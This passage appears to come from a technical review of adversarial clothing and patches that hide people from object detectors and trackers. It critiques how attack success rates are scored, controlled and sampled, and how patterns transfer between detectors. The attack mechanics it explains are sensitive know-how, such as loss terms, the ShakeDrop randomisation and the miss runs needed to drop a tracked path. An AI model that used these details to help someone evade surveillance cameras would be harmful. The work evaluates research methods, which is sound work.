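| AdvReal | 14.4% | 23.4% | 52.2% | 57.4% | 41.8% | 12.5% |
| AdvSerial | 8.7% | 17.6% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 15.8% | 7.5% |

AdvTexture and AdvSerial appear equally effective when the wearer stands still, but when the wearer's arms swing, the detector found the person in AdvTexture twice as often as the person in AdvSerial. A trial in which people only stand or turn on the spot can therefore miss large differences between garments. But the comparison probably favours AdvSerial, because the team used published versions of the older patterns, which may not have been made for this detector.

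Huang and colleagues say that moving limbs cover the pattern and expose more of the body. This could explain the results for walking and arm-swinging, but not the much lower detection rate for running, which also involves swinging arms. There were only ten videos, so some of the difference may come from how particular people moved. The team averaged its indoor and outdoor results because a preliminary analysis found no significant difference. Xu and colleagues had found a 17-point gap between indoor and outdoor results, so separate figures would have been useful.

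Movement also blurs the image. Someone who walks across the view at 1.4 m/s moves 2.8 cm during an exposure of a fiftieth of a second, or about 6% of the width of a 45 cm shirt. At a twenty-fifth of a second, which a camera may need in dim light, the blur doubles to 5.6 cm. A runner at 3 m/s would move 12 cm in that time, more than a quarter of the shirt's width. The blur covers the same share of the shirt at any distance. Blur should weaken a pattern with fine detail more than one with large shapes, and results from a trial in bright light may not hold at dusk. *FAB-Attack* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), another paper cited in *AdvTiles*, addresses attacks that account for both fabric and motion blur.

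Video gives the detector many chances to find the same person. An ASR of 80% could mean one long gap or a detection in every fifth frame, and a guard would notice the second much sooner. Huang and colleagues therefore added a term to their loss that rewards unbroken runs of misses. Each frame gets a value S, which is close to 1 if the person's score is well below the threshold and close to 0 if it is well above. The term is

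L = 1 − (sum of w × S) / (sum of w)

where the weight w of a frame grows with the number of misses just before it. In a simple version, a frame that follows three misses in a row has a weight of 4, and a frame that follows a detection has a weight of 1. Ending a run is then four times as costly. Adding this term alone raised the digital ASR on YOLOv5 from 82.75% to 85.41%.

In a simulated junction filmed from 4.5 m up, the longest run of misses on YOLOv2 was typically about 11 frames, which is less than half a second at the real camera's 25 frames per second. Many systems use a tracker, which follows a person from frame to frame and can bridge short gaps. The effect of the clothes depends heavily on the tracking software. The attack's success rate was 89.5% against ByteTrack, which relies on a detector, compared with 8.5% for ordinary clothes. Against SiamRPN++, which follows a person by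 appearance without a detector, it was 6.2%, barely above the 4.6% for ordinary clothes.

### What the trials covered

The first table compares the wearers, places and distances in eight clothing trials. For AdvTiles, "not stated" means not stated in the paper's main text.

| Trial | Wearers | Garments | Places | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2019 | 1 | 8 patterned tops | 10 | 2 |
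| Xu and colleagues, 2020 | 1 per video, plus 5 people in extra tests | T-shirts | Lift, hallway, street, new scenes; office, car park and crossroads in extra tests | From about 1 m to beyond 7 m |
| AdvTexture (Hu and colleagues), 2022 | 3 | T-shirts, skirts, dresses | Laboratory, outdoor path | 2 m; 1.6 to 7 m in a distance test |
| AdvCaT, 2023 | 3 | T-shirts and trousers | Indoors and outdoors | 3 m |
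| Cheng and colleagues, 2024 | 3 per garment | Shirts and trousers | 3 | 3.5 to 41 m |
| Print and metal film, 2026 | 5 | Clothes for visible and thermal cameras | Indoors and outdoors | 2 to 15 m |
| *AdvTiles*, 2026 | Not stated | T-shirts and trousers | Indoors and outdoors | Not stated |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | Not stated | Printed outfits | Indoors and outdoors | 3 m; 5 to 30 m in a distance test |

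The second table gives the camera set-up for the four trials that this section has discussed most.

| Trial | Camera height | Light and weather | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | iPhone X, plus an iPhone 11 in extra tests |
| Cheng and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Xiaomi phone, plus two other phones for the held sheet |
| *AdvTiles* | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
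| Huang and colleagues | 3 m indoors, 5 m outdoors | Good and poor light, weather not stated | Hikvision surveillance camera |

Only Huang and colleagues report a camera above head height, and it was no higher than 5 m. None of the four teams reports filming in rain, snow or fog, or with a camera in infrared mode. They give no results for wet, dirty or repeatedly washed clothes, for a coat or bag over the pattern, or for several cameras watching the same person. The vehicle trials have similar gaps in the weather conditions and distances they tested.

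Huang and colleagues' walk from 5 to 30 m under a raised camera comes closest to the conditions of a real street camera, since it combines distance, height, movement and two levels of light. Repeating it with a stated number of wearers, a randomly patterned control garment and a success rate for each distance would fill the most important gap.

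## Scoring a trial: success rates, control garments and sample size

After filming a trial, researchers decide which frames count as successes, and different rules can give different attack success rates for the same frames. How informative a rate is also depends on how often the detector misses people in other clothes and how many people took part.

### One set of frames, three success rates

Xu and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.7 and counted a success only if the detector missed the person in the adversarial T-shirt and found a normally dressed person in the same frame. Zhang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 and counted a success if no person box above that threshold had an IoU over 0.5 with the wearer's true box. Hu and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.5 for AdvCaT, but counted a person box as a detection if its IoU was at least 0.1.

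Suppose a trial produces 100 frames, each showing a wearer and a companion in ordinary clothes. The table sorts the frames by the best person box on the wearer and applies each scoring rule to them. Xu and colleagues give no IoU requirement for scoring, so their column counts any person box on the wearer as a detection.

| Frames | Best box on the wearer | Companion | Xu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
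|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Score 0.3, good fit | Found | Success | Success | Success |
| 25 | Score 0.6, good fit | Found | Success | Failure | Failure |
| 15 | Score 0.9, head and chest only, IoU 0.4 | Found | Failure | Success | Failure |
| 5 | None, frame badly blurred | Missed | Failure | Success | Success |
| 25 | Score 0.9, good fit | Found | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| **ASR** | | | **55%** | **50%** | **35%** |

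All three columns use the same shirt, detector and video. The high threshold adds 25 frames to the first count, and the strict IoU requirement adds 15 to the second. The order could change with other frames, so nobody can convert a rate from one rule to another without the boxes. If a team publishes every box with its score and IoU, readers can apply whichever rule they need.

Hu and colleagues attribute the usual IoU requirement of 0.5 to earlier tests, which used photographs of several people. In those photographs, a strict requirement stops a box on one person from counting as a detection of a neighbour. That problem doesn't arise when one person turns alone in front of a camera, so a lower requirement is fairer. The team considered 0.01 too low, because it could count stray boxes that barely touch the wearer as detections.

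The companion condition probably lowers the ASR by about 3 points at most, since both of Xu and colleagues' detectors found more than 97% of people in normal clothes. But it can't show whether the detector would have found the wearer in an ordinary shirt, because the companion may be closer to the camera or in an easier pose. Half of the team's 40 checkerboard videos show only one person, and the paper doesn't explain how the condition applies to a frame without a companion.

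*AdvTiles* has no such condition. In its main comparison, the ASR and recall add up to 100% in every row, so the ASR includes objects the detector would have missed without the attack.

### What random camouflage scores

The digital tests in *AdvTiles* show how common ordinary misses can be. The table compares the ASR of random camouflage with the ASRs of AdvCaT and AdvTiles from six horizontal directions. The last two columns give the excess success, which corrects for the control.

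| Viewing angle | Random camouflage | AdvCaT | AdvTiles | Excess success, AdvCaT | Excess success, AdvTiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 24.0% | 49.0% | 98.3% | 32.9% | 97.8% |
| 45° | 14.1% | 19.6% | 97.3% | 6.4% | 96.9% |
| 90° | 49.3% | 77.0% | 96.1% | 54.6% | 92.3% |
| 135° | 29.5% | 37.2% | 95.2% | 10.9% | 93.2% |
| 180° | 37.6% | 44.9% | 99.7% | 11.7% | 99.5% |
| 270° | 48.4% | 66.5% | 98.6% | 35.1% | 97.3% |

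At 90 degrees, the detector missed 77.0% of the figures in AdvCaT, but it also missed 49.3% of those in random camouflage, so AdvCaT's result is weaker than it looks. The angles of 90 and 270 degrees are presumably the two side views, where a person is narrower and harder to detect.

Excess success is the share of people whom the detector would have found in the control garment but missed because of the pattern:

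excess success = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the ASR of the adversarial garment and C is the ASR of the control. Out of 1,000 images at 90 degrees, the detector would miss 493 people in random camouflage and find 507. With AdvCaT it would miss 770, and the 277 additional misses are about 55% of the 507 people it would find in random camouflage.

AdvCaT's excess success fell from 58% at 3 m to 22% at 4.5 m and 5% at 7.5 m. At 9 m, AdvCaT scored slightly less than random camouflage (29.1% against 32.2%), which the formula converts to about −5%, so the pattern contributed nothing at that distance. AdvTiles' excess success fell from 95% at 3 m to 42% at 9 m.

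Subtracting the control's success rate can mislead when that rate is high. AdvTiles worked almost equally well at 45 and 90 degrees, with excess success of 97% and 92%, but its lead over random camouflage fell from 83 points to 47. The lead shrank mainly because there were only 51 points left to gain at 90 degrees.

The formula assumes that if the detector misses someone in the control, it would also miss them in the adversarial garment. It becomes useless when the control rate approaches 100%, as it did with Cheng and colleagues' random sheet at 50 m.

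An attack's success rate needs to be compared with a control rate from the same test. In the main comparison in *AdvTiles*, random camouflage had an ASR of 12.8%. The paper also gives 15 separate rates for random camouflage by distance, horizontal angle and vertical angle, and all of them are higher, from 14.1% to 49.3%. The two sets of results must therefore come from different images or even different detectors, since the main text doesn't name the detector for the separate rates. Using the 12.8% as the control for AdvCaT at 90 degrees would raise AdvCaT's excess success from 55% to 74%.

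### Ordinary clothes or a random pattern

Random camouflage may make a person harder to detect. In the same digital tests, the 2019 patch in its original form had a lower ASR than random camouflage at all five distances, including 1.4% against 16.8% at 3 m. Unless the patch made people easier to detect, the detector missed very few people at 3 m for reasons unrelated to their clothes, so the camouflage caused most of the 16.8%.

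Comparing an adversarial garment with ordinary clothes measures its total effect on detection, while comparing it with a random pattern of the same colours, material and coverage measures how much the optimisation adds. For the thermal coat of August 2026, which had an ASR of 80.11% indoors, the excess success is 79% over ordinary clothes and 73% over a coat with randomly placed squares. The choice of control matters little here, but it would matter for a garment whose random version already hides many people.

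Hu and colleagues filmed their control, clothes with a random camouflage pattern, as thoroughly as the adversarial clothes. The control had an attack success rate of 0% both indoors and outdoors, while AdvCaT had 86.46% indoors and 85.42% outdoors. AdvCaT's rates therefore need no correction for the control, but they apply only to the actors, places and distance in the trial.

Zhang and colleagues tested a random texture only on rendered people, so their filmed success rate of 96.09% against plain Faster R-CNN has no control garment. A version of the detector trained to resist attacks missed the actors in the same clothes in only 5.47% of frames, which is some indirect evidence that they were easy to detect, but that version may also be better at finding people in general. Filming the actors in ordinary clothes would have shown how often plain Faster R-CNN missed them without the adversarial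 pattern, and would have taken very little extra work.

A team should also film the control garment on the same wearer, along the same route and in the same light as the adversarial one. If it films the adversarial shirt in the morning and the plain one at dusk, any difference in the results could come from the shirt or the light. Alternating the garments during the session reduces this problem.

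### How many observations a video contains

Zhang and colleagues filmed two people turning in a circle and took evenly spaced frames from the videos. They don't give the number of frames, but it was probably 128, or 64 per person, because every rate from the videos in their table matches a multiple of 1/128. For example, 5.47%, 28.12%, 64.84% and 96.09% match 7, 36, 83 and 123 out of 128. The abstract gives one rate as 96.06%, which doesn't match a multiple of 1/128 and is probably a misprint for 96.09%.

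Those 128 frames contain much less information than 128 separate tests. Frames of one person show the same body, the same fit of clothes and often the same background. If the detector misses a tall man in a loose shirt in one frame, it's more likely to miss him in the next.

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent observations such a sample is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

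Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames per person and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames of the same person. If ρ is 0, the result of one frame does not help predict the result of another. If ρ is 1, all frames of a person have the same result, so each person counts as a single observation.

With 64 frames per person and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the 128 frames are worth

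128 / (1 + 63 × 0.5) = 128 / 32.5

or about 4 independent observations. The 0.5 is a guess, but much lower values also reduce the sample sharply:

| Assumed correlation | Independent observations in 128 frames of two people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 128 |
| 0.1 | 17.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 |

Taking more frames from the same videos would hardly help. With 640 frames per person and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is still 4. With ten people and 64 frames each, it rises to about 20.

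The number of independent tests affects how precisely we can estimate a success rate. If 123 of 128 independent tests succeeded, the true rate would probably lie between 91% and 98%. If four of four succeeded, the true rate could still be as low as 47%, because at that rate four successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.47⁴).

The 96.09% rate may describe the two actors very well, because evenly spaced frames of a turning person cover every side of the clothes. It is much weaker evidence about other people, and both actors were between 178 and 188 cm tall. The effective sample may also be slightly larger than calculated. AdvCaT's trial used 32 frames from each video. If Zhang and colleagues did the same, they had four videos, and treating those as independent would give about 8 observations.

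The table applies the formula to three filmed trials, again with a correlation of 0.5 between frames of the same person. The calculation for the thermal coat assumes that all eight volunteers wore each kind of clothing equally often.

| Trial | People | Frames per garment | Independent observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 2 | 128 | 4 |
| AdvCaT, 2023 | 3 | 192 | 6 |
| Thermal coat, August 2026 | 8 | 2,000 | 16 |

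The thermal coat trial has about ten times as many frames per garment as the AdvCaT trial but fewer than three times as many independent observations. AdvCaT's control rate was 0%, but if that figure comes from only six independent observations, the true rate could be well above zero.

Xu and colleagues filmed many short videos, which is usually better than filming a few long ones. They made 24, six in each of four places. But they compared three methods on two detectors, which apparently required six printed patterns, and only one person per video wore an adversarial shirt. If 24 is the total for all the shirts, each shirt appeared in only about four videos. The paper doesn't say how the videos were divided among the shirts.

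Comparisons between garments can be more reliable than the rates themselves. If the same three actors wear two patterns in the same places, their height and build affect both results. In such a comparison, AdvCaT optimised with the cloth simulation beat the version without it by 67 points, a gap too large to be explained by chance differences between frames. A 3-point lead in the same trial would be very weak evidence that one pattern worked better.

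Digital tests have a similar weakness. The test images in *AdvTiles* all show one 3D human model with a fixed shape, so the reported 0.3-point spread in its ASR on YOLOv5 can't reflect differences between bodies.

A paper should give the rate for each person and each video, so that readers can see how much results vary and estimate the correlation instead of guessing it. If three wearers had rates of 95%, 93% and 90%, the average of 93% would be informative. If they had 100%, 100% and 79%, the average would be the same, but the third wearer's result would deserve more attention.

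### From missed frames to a missed person

A camera that records 30 frames a second takes ten frames in a third of a second. If the software raises an alarm whenever it detects a person in any frame, a wearer has to go undetected in all ten to avoid an alarm.

If frames are independent, a detector that misses the wearer in 57% of them, as YOLOv2 did with Xu and colleagues' T-shirt, has a 0.57¹⁰, or about 0.4%, chance of missing the wearer ten times in a row. At a 96% miss rate, that chance is about 66%, but the chance of no detection over five seconds, or 150 frames, is only 0.2%.

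However, real misses come in runs, for the same reasons that frames are correlated. The table shows how this changes the chance of ten misses in a row. The middle column uses an assumed correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring frames.

| Miss rate per frame | Independent frames | Correlation of 0.8 | All ten frames alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.4% | 25% | 57% |
| 96% | 66% | 89% | 96% |

For the T-shirt, the answer could be anywhere from 0.4% to 57%, and the ASR alone can't narrow that range. Teams that film moving people already have the data to narrow it, and only have to report how long the runs of misses lasted or in what share of the videos the detector never found the wearer.

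Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the alarm rule. Many false detections last only a frame or two, so an operator may require several detections in a row before raising an alarm. That reduces false alarms but also makes the wearer less likely to trigger one. At a miss rate of 57%, the detector finds the wearer in 43% of frames. If the frames are independent, the chance that it finds the wearer in all of three given frames is 8% (0.43³).

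### Trackers and attacks on them

Trackers link the detector's boxes in successive frames into one path per object. An early study by Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, examined how missed frames affect a tracker. They studied the cameras of self-driving cars, whose software needs the paths of other vehicles to predict their movements.

In the common type of tracker they describe, each path has an estimated position and speed. The tracker predicts where the object will be in the next frame, then matches the prediction to the new box that overlaps it best. Two settings deal with the detector's mistakes:

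- The tracker starts a path only after the detector has found an object in a set number of frames. The recommended setting is a fifth of a second, or 6 frames at 30 frames a second.
- It deletes a path only after a set number of frames without a matching box. The recommended setting is two seconds, or 60 frames.

A pattern therefore has to cause 60 misses in a row to erase an object that already has a path. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack on the detector needs a success rate above 98%, since a single detection in 60 frames means a rate of 59/60, or 98.3%. This threshold is only a rough guide, because if frames are independent, a rate of 98.3% gives a 36% chance of 60 misses in a given 60 frames, and a rate of 96% gives 9%.

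A pattern can delay a new path more easily than end an existing one. If the detector finds the wearer in 43% of frames, and each frame is independent, the chance of a detection in all of six given consecutive frames is only 0.6%. Over ten seconds, the chance of at least one such run is about two in three. The same garment can therefore seem ineffective in a test that starts with a tracked person and fairly effective in one where the wearer has just entered the picture. A report on a tracker test should give both settings and say whether the wearer was already being tracked at the start.

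Jia and colleagues also showed that an attack can mislead a tracker without hiding the object for long. Their method, tracker hijacking, makes the detector replace the true box with a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the object and calculates a false speed from it. By the time the detector reports the real object again, the tracker's predicted position may be too far away to match. The old path can then continue without an object for up to two seconds, while the real object has no path until the tracker starts a new one.

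The team tested this on YOLOv3 with 20 driving clips, hand-picked from a random sample of 100. They counted an attack as successful if the tracker could not match the target vehicle to any existing path after the attack stopped. On average, the attack had to fool the detector in two to three consecutive frames, and with three frames it succeeded nearly every time. Attacks that only erased boxes succeeded at most about 25% of the time unless they lasted as long as the tracker waits before deleting a path. The shorter ones succeeded when the camera car changed direction during the gap, which put the target where the tracker didn't expect it.

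This is good evidence that the ASR on a detector doesn't predict what happens in a tracker. A high rate may have no effect on tracking, while a few well-placed errors may be enough to disrupt it. The study is weak evidence about clothing because it was entirely digital, its targets were vehicles, and the software computed the altered patch area separately for each attacked frame, whereas a printed shirt shows the same pattern throughout. It also counts objects that the detector finds again at once as successes, so a success doesn't mean that anything stayed hidden.

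Later work extended such attacks to people and to other kinds of tracker. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) describes itself as the first study of attacks on pedestrian trackers. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) covers attacks that transfer one tracked object's identity to another, and *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) deals with trackers that pass information about each object from frame to frame within a neural network. A tracker can confuse two people or lose track of one, and a garment's ASR measures neither error.

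AdvSerial's clothes usually defeated ByteTrack but barely affected SiamRPN++, so researchers should name the tracker when they report a success rate. Without a tracker test, an attack success rate measured on filmed footage only shows how well the attack works on single frames.

### A checklist for a reported success rate

1. **Which detector did the team test, and did they optimise the pattern on it?** Look for the version number.
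2. **Did they film a real garment?** If the rate comes from rendered or edited images, treat it as a result about the method and not about the clothes.
3. **What counts as a miss?** Find the confidence threshold, the IoU requirement and any further condition. Without them, the rate can't be compared with one from another paper.
4. **How did a control garment do?** It should have the same wearers, distances, angles and light. If there was no control, some of the successes may be ordinary misses.
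5. **What is the excess success at each distance and angle?** An overall average can hide conditions in which the pattern did no better than the control.
6. **How many people and videos are behind the rate?** Count these before the frames. With two or three wearers, small differences between garments mean little.
7. **Is the rate an average or a best case?** Check whether it covers every filmed condition, and whether the team chose the clips before or after seeing the results.
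8. **How long did the misses last?** Look for the longest run of misses and the share of videos without a single detection. If the claim concerns alarms or tracking, look for a test of the alarm rule or the tracker itself.

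## Testing on detectors the pattern was not made for

The highest success rates so far come from white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the detector. Outsiders seldom know which detector a camera system runs, so a claim that a pattern would fool that system depends on transfer, meaning whether the pattern also works on detectors it was not made for.

### Why a pattern may work on another detector

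Developers train many detectors on the same photographs, often from the COCO collection, so they probably rely on some of the same features of a person, such as the outline of the head and shoulders. A pattern that disrupts a shared feature should lower the scores of several detectors. But optimisation uses anything that lowers the score of the detector being attacked, including peculiarities that no other detector has.

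Suppose two detectors each give a pedestrian a score of 0.85. Pattern A lowers the first detector's score by 0.6, of which 0.5 comes from a peculiarity of that detector and 0.1 from a feature it shares with the second. Pattern B lowers the first detector's score by only 0.45, of which 0.05 comes from the peculiarity and 0.4 from the shared feature.

| Pattern | Score on the first detector | Score on the second detector |
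|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.45 |

A white-box test would favour A, although only B hides the person from both detectors at a threshold of 0.5.

The T-shirt patterns of Xu and colleagues behaved like A. The table sets the digital ASR of their three methods beside the transfer rates.

| Method | White-box, YOLOv2 | White-box, Faster R-CNN | Transfer between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
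| 2019 patch method | 24% | 22% | 10% and 10% |
| T-shirt method without cloth bending | 48% | 34% | 13% and 11% |
| T-shirt method with cloth bending | 74% | 61% | 13% and 10% |

The best method roughly tripled the white-box success rates but raised the transfer rates by at most 3 points. Both detectors were trained on COCO, so shared training data was not enough to make the attack transfer well. The team also says that transfer drops a lot in physical settings, but all the transfer rates it reports come from digital tests.

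### Three good results from AdvTiles

Six years later, *AdvTiles* reported much higher figures. A camouflage pattern made for YOLOv8 had a digital ASR of 75.8% on YOLOv5, 63.2% on YOLO26 and 97.2% on FCOS, a single-pass detector from 2019.

The team tested its patterns across ten detectors, which gives 90 pairings of a pattern with a detector it was not made for. It chose these three as examples of a pattern that performed "relatively well", so they are probably above average. The abstract gives an average ASR of 86.2% across several detectors but does not specify whether that includes white-box results.

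Of the three detectors, the pattern did best on FCOS, the only one that doesn't come from Ultralytics, which developed YOLOv8. A shared developer therefore doesn't explain the order of the results. FCOS may have more features in common with YOLOv8 than its name suggests, or it may miss many of the rendered people whatever they wear. The ASR of random camouflage on FCOS would help to settle this, but the main text doesn't give it.

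The team's main comparison included a control for YOLOv5, random camouflage, which had an ASR of 12.8%. If the transfer test used the same images, the excess success of the YOLOv8 pattern on YOLOv5 is (75.8 − 12.8) / (100 − 12.8), or 72%. That is a substantial effect, though smaller than the 97% for the pattern made for YOLOv5.

The gap between 10% in 2020 and 97.2% in 2026 can't be attributed to better transfer alone. Xu and colleagues edited a pattern onto part of a T-shirt in videos of real people, while the AdvTiles pattern covered a whole rendered outfit.

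### T-SEA: many versions of one detector

One way to improve transfer is to optimise against several detectors at once, as Xu and colleagues did with their min-max method. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) also uses several detectors and adjusts each one's weight during the optimisation. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried to get a similar benefit from a single detector in *T-SEA*.

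They treated poor transfer as overfitting. A model that has memorised its training photographs does badly on new ones, and a patch can likewise become too specialised for one detector. Developers reduce overfitting by varying the training data and switching off parts of the model at random. T-SEA does the same to the photographs, the detector and the patch:

- **Photographs.** The software slightly crops, rotates and recolours each training image.
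- **Detector.** A technique called ShakeDrop randomly changes the strength of some of the detector's internal calculations.
- **Patch.** In 90% of cases, the software covers a randomly placed part of the patch with a grey square, whose sides are 0.4 times those of the patch. The pattern therefore can't depend on one small area.

ShakeDrop works on residual blocks, parts of a network that add a correction to their input:

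output = z + k × F(z)

Here z is the input and F(z) is the correction. Normally k is 1. ShakeDrop keeps k at 1 in half of cases and otherwise picks a random value between 0 and 2. If z is 3 and F(z) is 2, the normal output is 3 + 2 = 5, but a k of 0.4 gives 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 and a k of 1.7 gives 3 + 1.7 × 2 = 6.4. The patch is therefore optimized against a slightly different detector at each step, without the need to train a new one.

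The team optimised its patches on the Inria photographs and tested them on eight detectors. It used each detector's own boxes on the unaltered images as the correct answers, so AP without a patch is 100%. The table shows four of the eight, and an asterisk marks a white-box attack.

| Patch | AP, YOLOv2 | AP, YOLOv3 | AP, YOLOv5 | AP, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 67.8% | 76.2% | 81.9% | 61.8% |
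| T-SEA, made for YOLOv2 | 1.7%* | 4.5% | 6.9% | 16.4% |
| T-SEA, made for YOLOv3 | 31.0% | 5.8%* | 58.0% | 37.6% |
| T-SEA, made for YOLOv5 | 11.6% | 16.8% | 1.4%* | 17.1% |
| T-SEA, made for Faster R-CNN | 9.3% | 4.1% | 10.5% | 3.1%* |

Every T-SEA patch lowered AP more than the grey patch did on every detector, so covering the body explains only part of the effect. But transfer depended heavily on which of the eight detectors was used to make the patch, with average AP on the other seven ranging from 9.2% to 47.9%. It was also asymmetrical, since the YOLOv2 patch lowered AP on YOLOv3 to 4.5%, while the YOLOv3 patch lowered it on YOLOv2 only to 31.0%. A single transfer rate is therefore of little use in judging a method unless the paper names the detector the patch was made on and the one it was tested on.

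Much of the improvement came from two adjustments that were simpler than the random changes. Huang and colleagues first reduced the size of the patch during optimisation and changed how the corrections to it shrink over time. With YOLOv2 as the source, the 2019 patch lowered the average AP on the other seven detectors to 36.5%. The two adjustments brought the average down to 16.6%, and adding the random changes brought it to 9.2%. The team suggests that a patch optimised at a smaller size develops larger shapes, which survive when the software shrinks it further.

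In a separate test with patterns made for YOLOv5, average AP on the other detectors fell from a baseline of 48.3% to 42.4% with varied photographs, 39.4% with ShakeDrop, 32.5% with the grey square and 19.6% with all three. The paper says the baseline includes the two adjustments, but it gives the same figure elsewhere for the unmodified 2019 method, so some of the apparent gain may come from the adjustments.

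Changing the photographs mattered as much as changing the detector. The team pasted the patch made for YOLOv5 into two other collections, one of 1,684 COCO photographs of people and one of 559 images from security cameras.

| Test images | AP on YOLOv5, white-box | Average AP on the other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Inria | 1.4% | 19.6% |
| COCO | 37.3% | 38.9% |
| Security cameras | 38.7% | 19.9% |

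The patch lost much of its effect on YOLOv5, the detector it was made for, when the photographs changed. On the security camera images, it was less effective against YOLOv5 than against the other detectors. A test that changes the detector but keeps the same set of photographs therefore leaves out part of what changes in a real camera system.

The only physical result in the paper is a demonstration in which YOLOv5 and SSD failed to detect a person showing the patch on an iPad. Huang and colleagues give no success rate and say physical attacks were not their main goal. An iPad produces its own light and does not fold, so the demonstration provides little evidence about printed clothes.

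### AdvReal: adding a rendered person

*AdvReal* (2025), which a journal published in 2026, combines ShakeDrop with more realistic images. Its software pastes the pattern into Inria photographs and, in the same step, renders it on the clothes of a 3D person in a street scene. It adds folds where the cloth is under stress, such as near the joints, and adjusts the figure's brightness and contrast to match the background. The loss is

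L = D₁ + D₂ + 2.5V

where D₁ is the detection loss on the edited photographs, D₂ the detection loss on the rendered images and V the smoothness term.

The team put each pattern on a long-sleeved top and trousers as 14 separate patches, which kept the covered area the same for nearly all methods. It then tested patterns made for YOLOv2 on seven other detectors. The table gives the digital ASR for some of them.

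| Pattern | YOLOv2, white-box | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | YOLOv12 | Faster R-CNN | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| 2019 patch | 33.6% | 3.5% | 51.5% | 16.5% | 6.1% | 30.3% |
| AdvTexture | 55.6% | 75.1% | 69.1% | 19.7% | 13.6% | 52.6% |
| T-SEA | 61.9% | 38.1% | 50.7% | 21.7% | 32.3% | 51.5% |
| AdvReal | 89.4% | 77.9% | 74.5% | 70.1% | 51.1% | 59.1% |

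Across all seven detectors, AdvReal averaged 66.8%, AdvTexture 40.1%, T-SEA 36.7% and random noise 4.3%. The low rates for random noise mean that the optimised patterns caused most of the misses.

The paper attributes the transfer results to the design of the detectors. It argues that YOLOv3 works much like YOLOv2, that the region proposals in Faster R-CNN filter out some of the disturbance, and that a transformer weakens the patch's effect by relating the patch to the whole image. AdvReal's own results fit this explanation, but those of the older patterns don't. The 2019 patch had almost no effect on YOLOv3, the detector most similar to YOLOv2, yet it hid about half the people from YOLOv5 and nearly a third from Deformable DETR. Design may matter, but these results aren't enough to predict transfer from the type of detector.

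The averages may also overstate AdvReal's lead over the older patterns. All but one of the rates in the full table match multiples of 1/462. The paper describes a training set of 462 images and a test set of 100, so the team may have scored the patterns on its training images. This would favour AdvReal, because the older patterns had not been optimised on those images.

Results for the same method can differ widely between papers. AdvCaT had an ASR of 0% on YOLOv5 in *AdvReal* and 73.6% in *AdvTiles*, although the two papers share an author. *AdvReal* attributes its result to AdvCaT's fine detail, which it says disappears at longer distances and lower resolution. The gap could also come from differences in how the teams made or applied the camouflage.

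The team used a confidence threshold of 0.5 and, for the transfer table, an IoU requirement of 0.5. As with AdvTexture, a lower IoU requirement changes the result. In a white-box test on Faster R-CNN, AdvReal's ASR was 99.6% at an IoU of 0.5 but 6.7% at 0.1. The 51.1% in the transfer table may therefore also include many cases where the detector still drew a box around the person, but the box fit badly.

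It is also unclear which part of the method helps transfer. Adding ShakeDrop alone raised the ASR from 87.5% to 89.2%, and the full method reached 93.7%, but the paper doesn't name the detector and presents these figures as a test of the attack in general. In its discussion of limits, the paper says that ShakeDrop and similar techniques improved transfer only slightly.

### What happened on filmed clothes

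The abstract of *AdvReal* reports an attack success rate of 70.13% on YOLOv12 "in physical scenarios". But the same figure appears in the paper's table of digital results, and the filmed distance tests used only YOLOv5, so the 70.13% should be treated as a digital result.

The filmed tests contain evidence of transfer, because the team printed patterns made for several detectors and ran YOLOv5 on all of them. The team took 111 pictures of each pattern in all, about 37 at each distance of 2, 3 and 4 m. The T-SEA pattern in this trial was apparently made for YOLOv2.

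| Pattern on the clothes | Good light: 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | Poor light: 2 m | 3 m | 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatPatch | 65% | 14% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvTexture | 97% | 82% | 21% | 97% | 83% | 23% |
| T-SEA | 84% | 94% | 81% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| AdvReal, made for YOLOv2 | 81% | 93% | 97% | 94% | 94% | 34% |
| AdvReal, made for YOLOv3 | 86% | 97% | 95% | 53% | 76% | 92% |
| AdvReal, made for Faster R-CNN | 100% | 100% | 92% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
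| AdvReal, made for YOLOv5 (white-box) | 84% | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 91% |

In good light, the AdvReal patterns made for other detectors worked about as well on YOLOv5 as the one made for it. The pattern made for Faster R-CNN did best overall, and in T-SEA's digital tests, patches made for Faster R-CNN also transferred well to YOLO models. The AdvReal results are better physical evidence of transfer than the iPad demonstration.

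The tables list no ordinary or randomly patterned clothes. NatPatch can partly serve as a control, because the detector missed nobody who wore it at 4 m. AdvReal nearly always hid its wearer at that distance in good light, so ordinary misses are unlikely to explain its result. At 2 m in good light, NatPatch had an ASR of 65%, although it reached only 16% on YOLOv5 in the digital test. Something other than the pattern may have caused misses at 2 m, such as the wearer being too close to fit fully in the picture.

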